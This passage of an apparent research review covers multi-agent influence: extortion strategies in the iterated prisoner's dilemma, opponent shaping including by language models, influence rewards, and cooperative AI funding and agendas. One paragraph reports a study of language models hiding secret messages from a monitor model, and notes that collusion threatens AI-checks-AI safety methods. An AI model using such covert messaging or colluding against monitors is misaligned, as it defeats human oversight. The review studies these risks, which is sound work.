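Keeping only the runs in which the influencer followed its instructions doesn't solve the problem, because those runs come mostly from the models that were willing to comply. Smith and colleagues think this selection makes coercion look more effective than it is. Comparing techniques within a condition can also mislead. In the scheduling task, coercion runs in which the influencer escalated its threats scored 0.40 below the baseline, but an influencer is most likely to escalate when the target has already refused.

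In a cleaner experiment, the researchers, rather than the influencer, would write the messages. They could send every target the same request and add a true argument, a false claim, a threat, or some combination of these. If the number of turns and the rule about compromise were the same in every condition, the researchers could attribute any difference in the targets' responses to the added message.

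## Influence on how another agent learns

In a single negotiation, an agent can influence only the decision its target is about to make. When agents A and B meet repeatedly, B also learns from what A does and uses that experience to decide what to do next time. A may therefore accept a worse result now to change B's later behaviour. A doesn't need to send a message or announce a threat, and B may not know that A is trying to influence it.

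The sealed-bid game, in which both agents prefer two low bids to two high ones but each gains by bidding high, is a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play many rounds, and each can base its next move on earlier rounds. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

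### Fixing the ratio between two scores

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a linear relation between the two long-run average scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$:

$$\alpha s_A+\beta s_B+\gamma=0 .$$

The relation holds whatever B does, and A needs to remember only the previous round. These strategies are called "zero-determinant" because the proof makes a determinant equal zero.

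In the extortion case, A claims a multiple of B's surplus, which is the amount by which B's average exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1. With a factor of 3, A enforces

$$s_A-1=3\,(s_B-1).$$

The table gives a strategy that does this. The "change" column shows how A's chance of cooperating next differs from its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | Payoffs (A, B) | A's chance of cooperating next | Change | (A's payoff − 1) − 3 × (B's payoff − 1) |
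|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only A cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only B cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is 1/26 of the last column. A's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so in the long run the changes average zero. The last column must then average zero, which is the relation A wanted. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a general proof of this kind. The proof makes no assumption about B, so B can't escape the relation with a longer memory or a cleverer strategy.

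If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. B then averages $3\times\tfrac{7}{11}=\tfrac{21}{11}$, or about 1.91, and A averages $\tfrac{41}{11}$, or about 3.73. If B tosses a coin each round, it averages 1.52 and A averages 2.56. If B always defects, both average 1. B's best option is therefore to cooperate every time, even though A gains three points for every point B gains.

A higher factor raises A's score, but with diminishing returns. At a factor of 5, the best scores are 3.94 for A and 1.59 for B. As the factor grows without limit, A's score approaches 4.33 and B's approaches 1, at which point B has no reason to cooperate.

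A can also fix B's average score at any value from 1 to 3, though it can't fix its own. For example, if A cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four outcomes in the table, B averages exactly 2 whatever it does. Press and Dyson point out that A could vary the score it sets according to some arbitrary feature of B's last 1,000 moves, and so train B to show that feature. In a 2012 discussion on the website Edge, Press proposed using this power peacefully, through a treaty in which each player sets the other's score to 3 and lowers it only if its own score drops.

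### Adapting, holding out and extorting back

An opponent that adjusts its strategy in small steps to raise its own score tends to learn to cooperate with an extorter. Press and Dyson simulated such opponents against an extorter with an extortion factor of 5, and all of them eventually gave the extorter its maximum score. They did not prove that this always happens.

An opponent that understands what A is doing can hold out by defecting. With a factor of 3, B then gets 0.91 less per round than if it cooperated fully, and A gets 2.73 less. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Holding out makes sense if A might notice and lower its factor. If A has fixed its strategy and stopped monitoring B, B gains nothing by holding out. Fixing a strategy is therefore a form of commitment, like the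 code that made A's one-off threat credible.

If both players extort with a factor of 3, each tries to make its own surplus three times the other's. Both can succeed only if both surpluses are zero, so each player gets 1. Tit-for-tat, which enforces equal scores (a factor of 1), also ends up with 1 against an extorter. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) describes a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin that shows how these low payoffs hurt an extorter. An extorter with a factor of 2 won the second-highest number of matches but came second to last in total points.

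Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which players copy successful strategies. Extorters helped to break up populations of constant defectors but lasted only in very small populations, because they met each other more often as they spread. They did much better when the two players came from separate populations that adapted at different speeds. In one simulation, the slower population learned to extort the faster one and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Being slow helped because a faster extorter would have been tempted to always defect against the cooperators it had produced, which would have taught them to stop cooperating.

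People often resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, found that extorters outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result and suggests that participants in the earlier experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn. In D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo’s *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021), people did the extorting. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down when they tried.

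A fixed strategy can also discourage extortion. Against an "unbending" strategy, an extorter earns less the higher it sets its extortion factor, so its best choice is a factor of 1. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) shows that some unbending strategies can also steer a selfish learner toward cooperation. Like an extorter, the steering player influences the learner by how it responds to each move, but it doesn't exploit the learner.

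### Anticipating the other agent's next lesson

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies by hand. In opponent shaping, an agent learns for itself how to influence another agent's learning. It helps to start with an agent that doesn't do this, which researchers call a naive learner. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the adjustable numbers that determine each agent's strategy, and let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be their expected total payoffs. A naive A treats B's strategy as fixed and takes a step of size $\delta$ in the direction that most increases its own payoff:

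$$\theta_A\leftarrow\theta_A+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_A}V_A(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA, which instead considers what A's payoff will be after B's next naive step, of size $\eta$. Because B's step depends on A's current strategy, A can adjust its strategy to change that step. The resulting update is

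$$\theta_A\leftarrow\theta_A+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_A}V_A+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_B}V_A)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_A}\nabla_{\theta_B}V_B .$$

In the added term, $\nabla_{\theta_B}V_A$ measures how A's payoff changes with B's strategy. The last factor measures how a change in A's strategy alters the direction in which B learns.

Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. Suppose A cooperates with probability $p$ if B cooperated in the last round and $q$ if it defected, while B cooperates with a constant probability $y$. A's rate of cooperation is $a=yp+(1-y)q$. Measured from mutual defection, the average payoffs per round are

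$$V_A=2y-a,\qquad V_B=2a-y .$$

Let $p$, $q$ and $y$ all start at 0.5. If A learns naively, its gradient is −0.5 for both $p$ and $q$, so it lowers both, because cooperating lowers its payoff and it assumes that B won't react. B also learns to defect, since A treats it the same whether or not it cooperates. With $\eta=0.5$, LOLA's extra term adds 2 to the gradient for $p$ and subtracts 2 from the gradient for $q$. As a result, $p$ rises (+1.5) and $q$ falls faster (−2.5), which means A is learning to reward cooperation and punish defection. Once $p-q$ exceeds 0.5, B gains by cooperating, so its naive learning raises $y$.

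In the full experiment, both agents could respond to the previous round. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing something like tit-for-tat. LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid and can take each other's coins, which costs the coin's owner points. Naive agents took coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own. That share fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate the other's strategy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly.

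A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner scored −1.28, and the naive learner scored −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA agent gained more, as an extorter would. Two LOLA agents each scored −1.04. When one of the two was changed to assume that its opponent was a LOLA agent, both scores fell, to −1.17 for that agent and −1.14 for the ordinary LOLA agent.

When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly predicts that the other will take a naive step. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) explains that LOLA can fail because each agent acts on the assumption that the other will comply. This can move the pair away from a stable outcome that neither had a reason to leave. The paper's remedy keeps a term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped from their calculation. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA's behaviour "arrogant", because a LOLA agent tries to shape its opponent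 without adapting to being shaped itself.

### Shaping over many updates

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and requires knowledge of how its opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, which avoids both limitations by treating the opponent's learning as a "meta-game" in which each move is the shaping agent's choice of strategy for a whole episode of the original game. After each episode, the opponent updates its strategy and the shaper chooses again. The shaper's reward is its total payoff over many episodes, so it can learn by ordinary trial and error to accept early losses that make the opponent easier to exploit later.

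*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners, but that two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn reciprocity. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified M-FOS for use in larger games.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted these methods to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and chose each move by producing a single word or letter. The naive learner updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a count of all the outcomes so far. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

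| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (zero-sum) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with mutual cooperation best for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, while the shaper consistently led its opponent to hunt the stag. In the last row, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then taught the opponent to cooperate and cooperated itself. Whether shaping helps or harms the target depends on the shaper's own payoffs and on which agent it is paired with.

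The opponent scored only 0.10 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. Press and Dyson's extorter has to leave its victim a reason to cooperate, but this shaper didn't. The opponent also scored less than it could have guaranteed itself in matching pennies, where tossing a coin would have earned it an average of 0. Its learning had probably stalled. An agent finds out what a move is worth by trying it, and an opponent that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting. To test this, the researchers could freeze the shaper and make the opponent defect in a tenth of the rounds while it continues to learn. If its score rose back to 1, the shaper had exploited a lack of exploration that is fairly easy to fix.

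It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from updating slowly. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that giving an ordinary learner a summary of past outcomes wasn't enough on its own to shape an opponent. But that learner updated as often as its opponent did, and Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations suggest that updating slowly is an advantage in itself. A control with a slow learner that sees only the last round would help separate the effect of slow updating from the effect of the summary.

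### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Another agent can shape a language model even when the model's weights are fixed, because the model can also adapt to what happens within a conversation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this kind of adaptation in small sequence models, which predict what comes next from the history so far. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, and weren't told which they were facing.

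These agents learned to cooperate with each other. If they were told who their opponent was, or trained only against another learner, they ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues traced the cause in three steps:

1. They trained an agent against the fixed strategies only. It learned to work out which strategy it was facing and to switch to the best response within the same game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by using its tendency to adapt.
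3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative, within games and over the course of training.

Two of Press and Dyson's extorters would hold each other to a payoff of 1, because their strategies are fixed and neither can give in to the other's pressure. Weis and colleagues' agents extort but also adapt, so each yields a little and the gains add up. Cooperation here depends on both agents being open to influence. The second step shows what happens when only one of them is. A deployed model that adapts to its conversation partner could be that agent. Weis and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to large language models, but their experiments covered only small networks in this one game.

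### A reward for having influence

The agents described so far influence others only when doing so raises their own payoff. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influence itself. An agent's reward at each step is $r=\alpha e+\beta c$, where $e$ is its ordinary reward from the environment, $c$ is its causal influence on the other agents, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

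To calculate the influence on B, the method takes the probabilities of B's next action given what A actually did. It then asks what those probabilities would have been if A had done something else, and averages over A's possible actions. This average describes how B would act if it took no account of A. The influence reward is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

$$c=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a_B\mid a_A,s)\ \Big\|\ \sum_{\tilde a_A}p(a_B\mid\tilde a_A,s)\,p(\tilde a_A\mid s)\Big],$$

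where $s$ is the situation, $\tilde a_A$ is an action that A might have taken, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With several other agents, A receives the sum.

For example, suppose A turns left or right with equal probability. B goes to shop 1 with probability 0.9 if A turns left and 0.1 if A turns right. On average, B goes there half the time. When A turns left, its influence reward is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)\approx0.37$. If B ignored A, the reward would be 0.

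Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games in which individual and group interests conflict. In Cleanup, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many at once. Groups with the influence reward earned more in total than groups of ordinary learners. In Cleanup, one agent learned to move only when going after apples, so its movements showed others where apples were.

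The formula rewards an agent for its effect on others, regardless of who benefits. In the shop example, A earns 0.37 whether shop 1 has the camera B wants or has sold out of it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the same point about this reward.

The results may have been good because the other agents could ignore unhelpful signals, and A loses its influence reward if B stops responding. This protection fails when B can't ignore what A does. If A stands in a doorway and B has to walk around it, B's action depends strongly on A's, and A gets a reward for blocking. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds an influence reward to a reward that the whole team shares. The shared reward gives agents a reason to use their influence for the team, but agents with separate interests don't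 have that reason.

### Telling help from exploitation

One could call shaping exploitative if it leaves the target worse off than it would have been otherwise. By this definition, the language-model shaper that reduced its opponent's score from 1 to 0.10 was exploitative. Press and Dyson's extorter is not, because its victim gets 1.91 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection, and neither is LOLA against a naive learner. But the result depends on the baseline. The victim could have scored 3 with a partner that plays tit-for-tat, and the extorter looks much worse by that comparison.

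Another check is whether the target could do better by responding differently to the shaper's final strategy. Persuasion models similarly require that following a recommendation be in the receiver's interest. The opponent that gets 0.10 fails this check because it could get at least 1 by defecting, so something has gone wrong with its learning. The extorter's victim passes because cooperating is its best response. The opponent in Chicken also passes, since it is right to swerve once the shaper has made clear that it won't. The check therefore detects mistaken learning, but it misses cases where the target has correctly learned its best response and still has a bad deal.

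An observer could also look for extortion in the shaper's moves. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that the formal definition requires a precise algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperation. Probabilities estimated from a limited record will almost never satisfy it exactly, so an observer has to measure how close a strategy comes to satisfying it. The observer also needs records of play against more than one opponent. Against an opponent that always defects, for example, an extorter and tit-for-tat both soon defect as well, so their records look much the same.

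Changing the partner is more informative. LOLA and M-FOS both look cooperative when they play copies of themselves, but they take more than an equal share from naive learners. A test that used only copies, or only partners that always retaliate, would miss this. A better test would include a naive learner, a player that always cooperates and a player that cooperates only for an equal split, and would record the agent's share of the surplus with each. The agent should also have no way to recognise its test partners. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund mention strategies studied by Adami and Hintze that extort only players without a certain tag. An agent using such a strategy would pass any test in which its partners carried the tag.

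## How far cooperative AI research covers these interactions

Opponent shaping also belongs to the wider field of cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the first full agenda for the field and defines it by its aim of improving joint welfare. According to the paper, this requires understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms, contracts and reputation systems.

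The cooperative AI agenda takes what each agent wants as given. Alignment research tries to make an AI agent want what its owner wants, while cooperative AI deals with several parties whose interests all count. The agenda steers researchers away from zero-sum games and discusses exclusion, collusion and coercion mainly as possible downsides of the research.

### How rare is pure conflict?

One reason for turning away from zero-sum games is that few games are purely competitive. When two players each choose between two actions, there are four possible outcomes. If each player ranks these from best to worst without ties, there are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the labels on either player's actions doesn't change the game, so there are only 576 / 4 = 144 different games. The two rankings are exact opposites in 6 of them. In the other 138, there is at least one pair of outcomes where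 both players prefer the same one. Pure conflict is rarer still with three players, since two of them can usually join forces.

This count doesn't show how often each game comes up in practice. Any shared preference, however small, also counts as common interest, so two armies are playing a mixed-motive game even if they agree only that mutual annihilation would be the worst outcome.

Dafoe and colleagues also counted how often each research field cited papers on multi-agent problems with conflicting interests, mixed motives and common interests. They sorted the papers into these groups using keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional". Work on conflicting interests received about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

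The researchers call their method a rough proxy. Keyword matching can't distinguish a paper about winning at chess from one that uses chess to test a general search method. A machine learning paper may cite a famous Go program only as an example of what neural networks can do. Both problems probably inflate the figure for machine learning. The count supports the claim that machine learning paid more attention to conflict than economics did, but not that it studied little else, since the figure is only 15% of citations.

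The count also predates agents built on large language models. Hammond, Chan and colleagues say in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that until recently most multi-agent work focused on either pure cooperation or pure competition, but they give no figures. For a better count, people could read a random sample of papers and record which kind of game each one studies.

Researchers who move away from zero-sum games still have to deal with threats and lies. In a zero-sum game, agent A has no use for a threat, because anything that harms agent B already benefits A. Cheap talk is useless too, since B should ignore any message that A wants it to believe. A threat of a bidding war can work only because both agents would rather avoid the war. Dafoe and colleagues list trust, deception and commitment among the problems that arise when motives are mixed.

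### Whose joint welfare?

An improvement in joint welfare can come at somebody else's expense. In the bidding game for the camera, A and B each gain 20 on average if both bid 60 and 15 if both bid 70. They could keep the bids low with an enforceable contract, but they may not need one if they meet repeatedly. Suppose that after each sale they meet again with probability $d$, and that each bids 60 until the other bids 70, after which it always bids 70. An agent does at least as well by keeping to 60 when

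$$\frac{20}{1-d}\ \ge\ 30+\frac{15d}{1-d},\quad\text{that is, when } d\ge\tfrac23 .$$

The two agents then gain 10 more per sale between them, and the shop gets 10 less. They have solved a cooperation problem if only their own welfare counts, but if the shop's counts too, they have only moved money from the shop to themselves. Dafoe and colleagues regard this kind of collusion as harmful, but a definition based on joint welfare doesn't rule it out unless it also specifies whose welfare counts.

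Hammond and colleagues give collusion more prominence, listing it as one of three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

Software may learn to collude without anybody intending it. Many German petrol stations began to set their prices by algorithm in 2017. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that the algorithms raised margins over the wholesale price by 9% in markets with more than one seller, and by 28% in markets with exactly two. This fits the repeated bidding game, where a ring is harder to sustain with more members: with three bidders, $d$ would have to be at least 5/6 for the ring to hold. Higher margins don't prove collusion, since an algorithm may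 just be better at detecting when customers will pay more. But that wouldn't readily explain why the effect was largest with two sellers.

Agents that communicate may also hide what they are agreeing to. In a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues, one language model tried to pass a secret to another inside an innocent-looking message while an equally capable monitor model checked what it wrote. GPT-4 passed the secret undetected 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%, while GPT-2 showed no ability to do this. The models succeeded more often when they shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. These models are now old, and the more capable ones did better, so current models may succeed more often.

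The known remedies for collusion are narrow. A marketplace can hinder collusion between trading programs by making prices move in larger steps. An overseer can reword messages to scramble any hidden content, although watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in text) have proved surprisingly hard to remove this way. Collusion also threatens safety methods that use one AI system to check another, because these methods depend on the two not working together.

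Another problem with measuring joint welfare is that coercion can succeed without waste. Hammond and colleagues define conflict, in a mixed-motive setting, as any outcome where one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. By this definition, a successful threat isn't conflict. When B yields to the threat of a bidding war, A gains the 4 that B loses, and any other outcome would be worse for A. Only a failed threat meets the definition, because the resulting bidding war harms both agents.

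The same is true of Press and Dyson's extorter. Once its victim always cooperates, neither score can rise unless the other falls. Hammond and colleagues discuss coercion and extortion as examples of conflict, but their definition doesn't cover what is wrong with a threat that works. To capture that, a measure has to depend on how the agents divide the gains and what would have happened without the threat.

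### From downsides to research subjects

Hammond and colleagues' report came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field. Besides the three kinds of failure, it describes seven factors that can lead to them:

- **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others don't.
- **Network effects:** errors or attacks spread from agent to agent.
- **Selection pressures:** training and competition favour harmful traits.
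- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to each other produce feedback loops.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents can't make believable promises, or can make believable threats.
- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** attackers use many agents, or exploit the links between them.

Deception comes under information asymmetries, and threats come under both conflict and commitment. Selection pressures concern how agents' preferences form, which the 2020 agenda set aside by taking those preferences as given. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents selected for outperforming others could become spiteful, aggressive or deceptive, much as agents that maximise their lead in a contest will sacrifice their own payoff to hurt a rival.

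The Cooperative AI Foundation has since funded work on both spite and coercion. Mia Taylor's project at the Center on Long-Term Risk examines whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal such as spite during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University is developing ways to measure the abilities that enable AI systems to coerce, and to model the risks at different levels of ability. According to her project summary, some of these abilities, such as making commitments more credible, are also essential for cooperation.

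In its *Research Grants 2025* call for proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave priority to understanding and evaluating agents' "cooperation-relevant capabilities and propensities". The foundation said that the most important cooperation failures occur between agents with different objectives, and that it was much less likely to rate work on fully shared goals as high-impact. The 2020 agenda had already turned away from pure conflict, and the 2025 call also turned away from pure common interest. Most of the ways one agent influences another fall between these extremes, in mixed-motive cases.

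In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, issued a joint funding call. According to the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, projects could request up to \$1 million over one to two years. Applications closed in August, with decisions due in the autumn.

The research agenda for the call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is mostly about large populations of agents with different owners. It asks for realistic test environments, a science of how agent networks behave, stronger infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitments, and oversight methods that can detect collusion. It draws on Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) for the point that people can copy, simulate and inspect software agents,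 which makes some familiar trust problems harder and offers new solutions to others. For example, an agent could delegate a decision to a smaller program that others can check, to prove that it will keep a promise.

### What the tests measure

Many of the field's tests measure group performance, which may reveal little about how the members influenced each other. An exception is Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that the Cooperative AI Foundation used for a 2023 contest. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams and tested how well agents adapted to unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive games. Its scenarios called for coordination, bargaining, and enforcement or commitment, so an agent might need to punish others as well as help them.

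GovSim, which the foundation also supports, tests whether groups of language models can share a fishing lake, a pasture or a pollution limit without using it up. Hammond and colleagues report that the best of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. They also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Populations of Claude models cooperated about 80–90% of the time, while GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined. Gemini populations often fell below 60%.

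Suppose four agents share a lake that can supply 40 tonnes of fish a month. They might agree to take 10 tonnes each. One agent might instead threaten the others until they settle for 5 each, leaving 25 for itself, or shut them out and take all 40. In every case the total catch is the same and the fish stock survives. A measure of equality would pick out the fair agreement, but it couldn't show whether an unequal split came from a threat or from ordinary bargaining. To distinguish these, a test would also have to record what each agent was able to do, what the others told it, and what it expected to happen if it refused.

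Some researchers are trying to measure more than the group's success. Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine have a grant for a set of conversational tests of negotiation, deception, modelling other agents and moral reasoning. Eugene Vinitsky will use his grant to test whether agents in the strategy game Welfare Diplomacy can form stable coalitions with strangers and withstand exploitative strategies.

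### Which routes get attention

The table shows how the 2020 agenda, the 2025 report and the 2026 call treat each route, along with 17 grants from 2021 to July 2025. The grants come from the foundation's lists, which may omit some. In the table, "means" is short for "a means to cooperation or safety".

| Route | 2020 agenda | 2025 report | 2026 call | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Means (trains skill, keeps prices down); risk | Means (keeps markets efficient); risk (favours spite) | Absent by name; implied by work against collusion | A main subject of one, together with cooperation |
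| Blocking | Examples only | Risk, in an example | Means (access control); risk (resisting shutdown) | Part of the main subject of one, as "hindering" |
| Persuasion | Means (negotiation, argument) | Means (choosing what to reveal); risk | Means (choosing what to reveal); risk (manipulation) | Means (negotiation) |
| Deception | Risk | Risk | Risk, as manipulation and covert messages | Risk, measured in one |
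| Coercion | Risk; means (punishment) | Risk; means (deterrence) | Risk, in a brief mention of threats | Main subject of one |
| Shaping | Means, under teaching | Means | Absent by name; adaptive incentives come closest | Main subject of one, as a means |

Blocking may be the least covered, since none of the three documents treats it as a separate subject. The 2020 agenda mentions a driver who waits for a parking space and blocks the cars behind because one of them might take it. It also gives parents physically restraining a child from running into the road as an example of coercion, but this is closer to blocking, since the parents remove an option rather than threaten the child.

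The 2025 report has a clearer case, in which an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Hammond and colleagues present this as a social dilemma, in which individual and collective interests diverge. If a town has 50 restaurants with 20 tables each, 20 such users could reserve all 1,000 tables and eat only 20 dinners. The effect is the same as when A reserves a camera it doesn't intend to buy, although nobody here wants to stop anyone else from eating. A small charge for each booking would discourage this, because the fiftieth reservation is worth almost nothing to the user.

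Other evidence suggests that blocking doesn't get the least attention. The 2026 call asks how platforms should decide which agents to admit and when to revoke an agent's identity, and it suggests circuit breakers and limits on how fast agents can act. These are ways to block agents for safety. The call doesn't mention opponent shaping and mentions threats only briefly. One of the largest grants, \$500,000 to Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, is for a study of how people judge agents that help or hinder each other. The coercion grant was 639,830 Swedish kronor, well under \$100,000, and the grant for scaling up opponent shaping was £10,000.

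These documents therefore name blocking less often than the other routes, but it's not clear that blocking gets the least attention. Researchers may miss relevant methods because there is no shared name for it. For example, the foundation funded work on Stackelberg games in which the leader's strategy encourages others to cooperate, and interdiction models use the same structure for blocking. None of the grants mentions counterplanning, although its methods could help predict which agents will get in each other's way.

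### Should the field cover more?

One argument for wider coverage is that cooperation can depend on punishment. A contract works because each party agrees to a penalty for breaking it, so researchers who study only promises would miss part of what makes promises credible. Dafoe and colleagues accept this and say that cooperation and coercion are often deeply intermixed.

Competition can also help by leading firms to lower prices and work harder, and it can train an agent by supplying opponents that improve as the agent does. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that competition between groups may have driven many of the great advances in cooperation, from multicellular life to modern states. But many states also grew by conquest, so the historical record doesn't separate the effects of cooperation from those of coercion.

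The same ability can serve both promises and threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack works better if the victim believes the attacker will restore the files after payment. A tool that makes promises more credible would therefore help attackers as well as honest traders. Researchers who design such a tool for cooperation would need to study extortion to know how attackers could use it.

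One argument against wider coverage is that the field would lose its focus. Dafoe and colleagues wanted a precise scope because they feared that "cooperative AI" might come to mean anything good that AI does. They also preferred the name to "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" because it conveys a social purpose. If the field studied every way one agent can affect another, it would be hard to distinguish from general multi-agent research. In addition, many researchers already study competition in two-player games.

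That objection is strongest for research on how to win and weaker for research on how competition, threats and lies affect joint welfare, because such research keeps the original purpose. The 2025 report, for example, studies collusion and extortion as ways that groups of agents fail.

The other main objection is that studying coercion could spread the skill. A test that scores how well an agent coerces others could also serve as a reward for training it to coerce. To reduce this risk, researchers could test only how well agents *resist* a fixed set of threats, as Oesterheld and colleagues did for surrogate goals. But an agent that passes such a test may still fail against new threats, just as KataGo's defences stopped known attacks but failed against new ones. A thorough test of resistance may therefore require training an agent to make better threats, which would bring back the original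 risk.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. Cheap talk may be one, because an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. Ignoring such messages is easier for an agent that learns over many rounds than for one in a single negotiation. In Smith and colleagues' scheduling task, all three target models often gave in to an influencer instructed to deceive them. The ability to make contracts that need everyone's consent may also help cooperation more than coercion, because a threatener can't impose such a contract alone. But these contracts protect only those who sign them, not outsiders such as the shop that faces a bidding ring.

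### Do gains in coercive skill cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues also argue that spreading coercive skill may do little harm if everyone gets it, just as two chess players who both train don't get far ahead of each other. By contrast, they argue, gains in cooperative skill add up. They think the argument is strongest when coercion merely transfers wealth, but they expect deterrence to often limit the harm from destructive abilities as well.

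The contest for a prize of 100 can show when the first part of this argument holds. Here the prize is wealth that A and B each try to force the other to give up. As before, each spends 25 and keeps 25 on average. If new skills make every unit of effort three times as effective for both, the gains cancel exactly, so each still spends 25 and keeps 25 on average.

They don't cancel if the new skills make the contest more decisive. Suppose the chance of winning now depends on effort raised to the power 1.5, so a small lead matters more. The agents are still evenly matched, but each spends 37.5 and keeps only 12.5.

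If only A's effort becomes three times as effective in the original contest, both agents spend 18.75 in equilibrium and A wins 75% of the time. A keeps 56.25 on average and B keeps 6.25. The agents waste less in total than before, so their joint welfare rises from 50 to 62.5, but B loses three quarters of what it kept before. Dafoe and colleagues limit their claim to skills that spread widely, which excludes this case. Agents may well differ in practice, though, as Smith and colleagues' target models did in how often they gave in to coercion.

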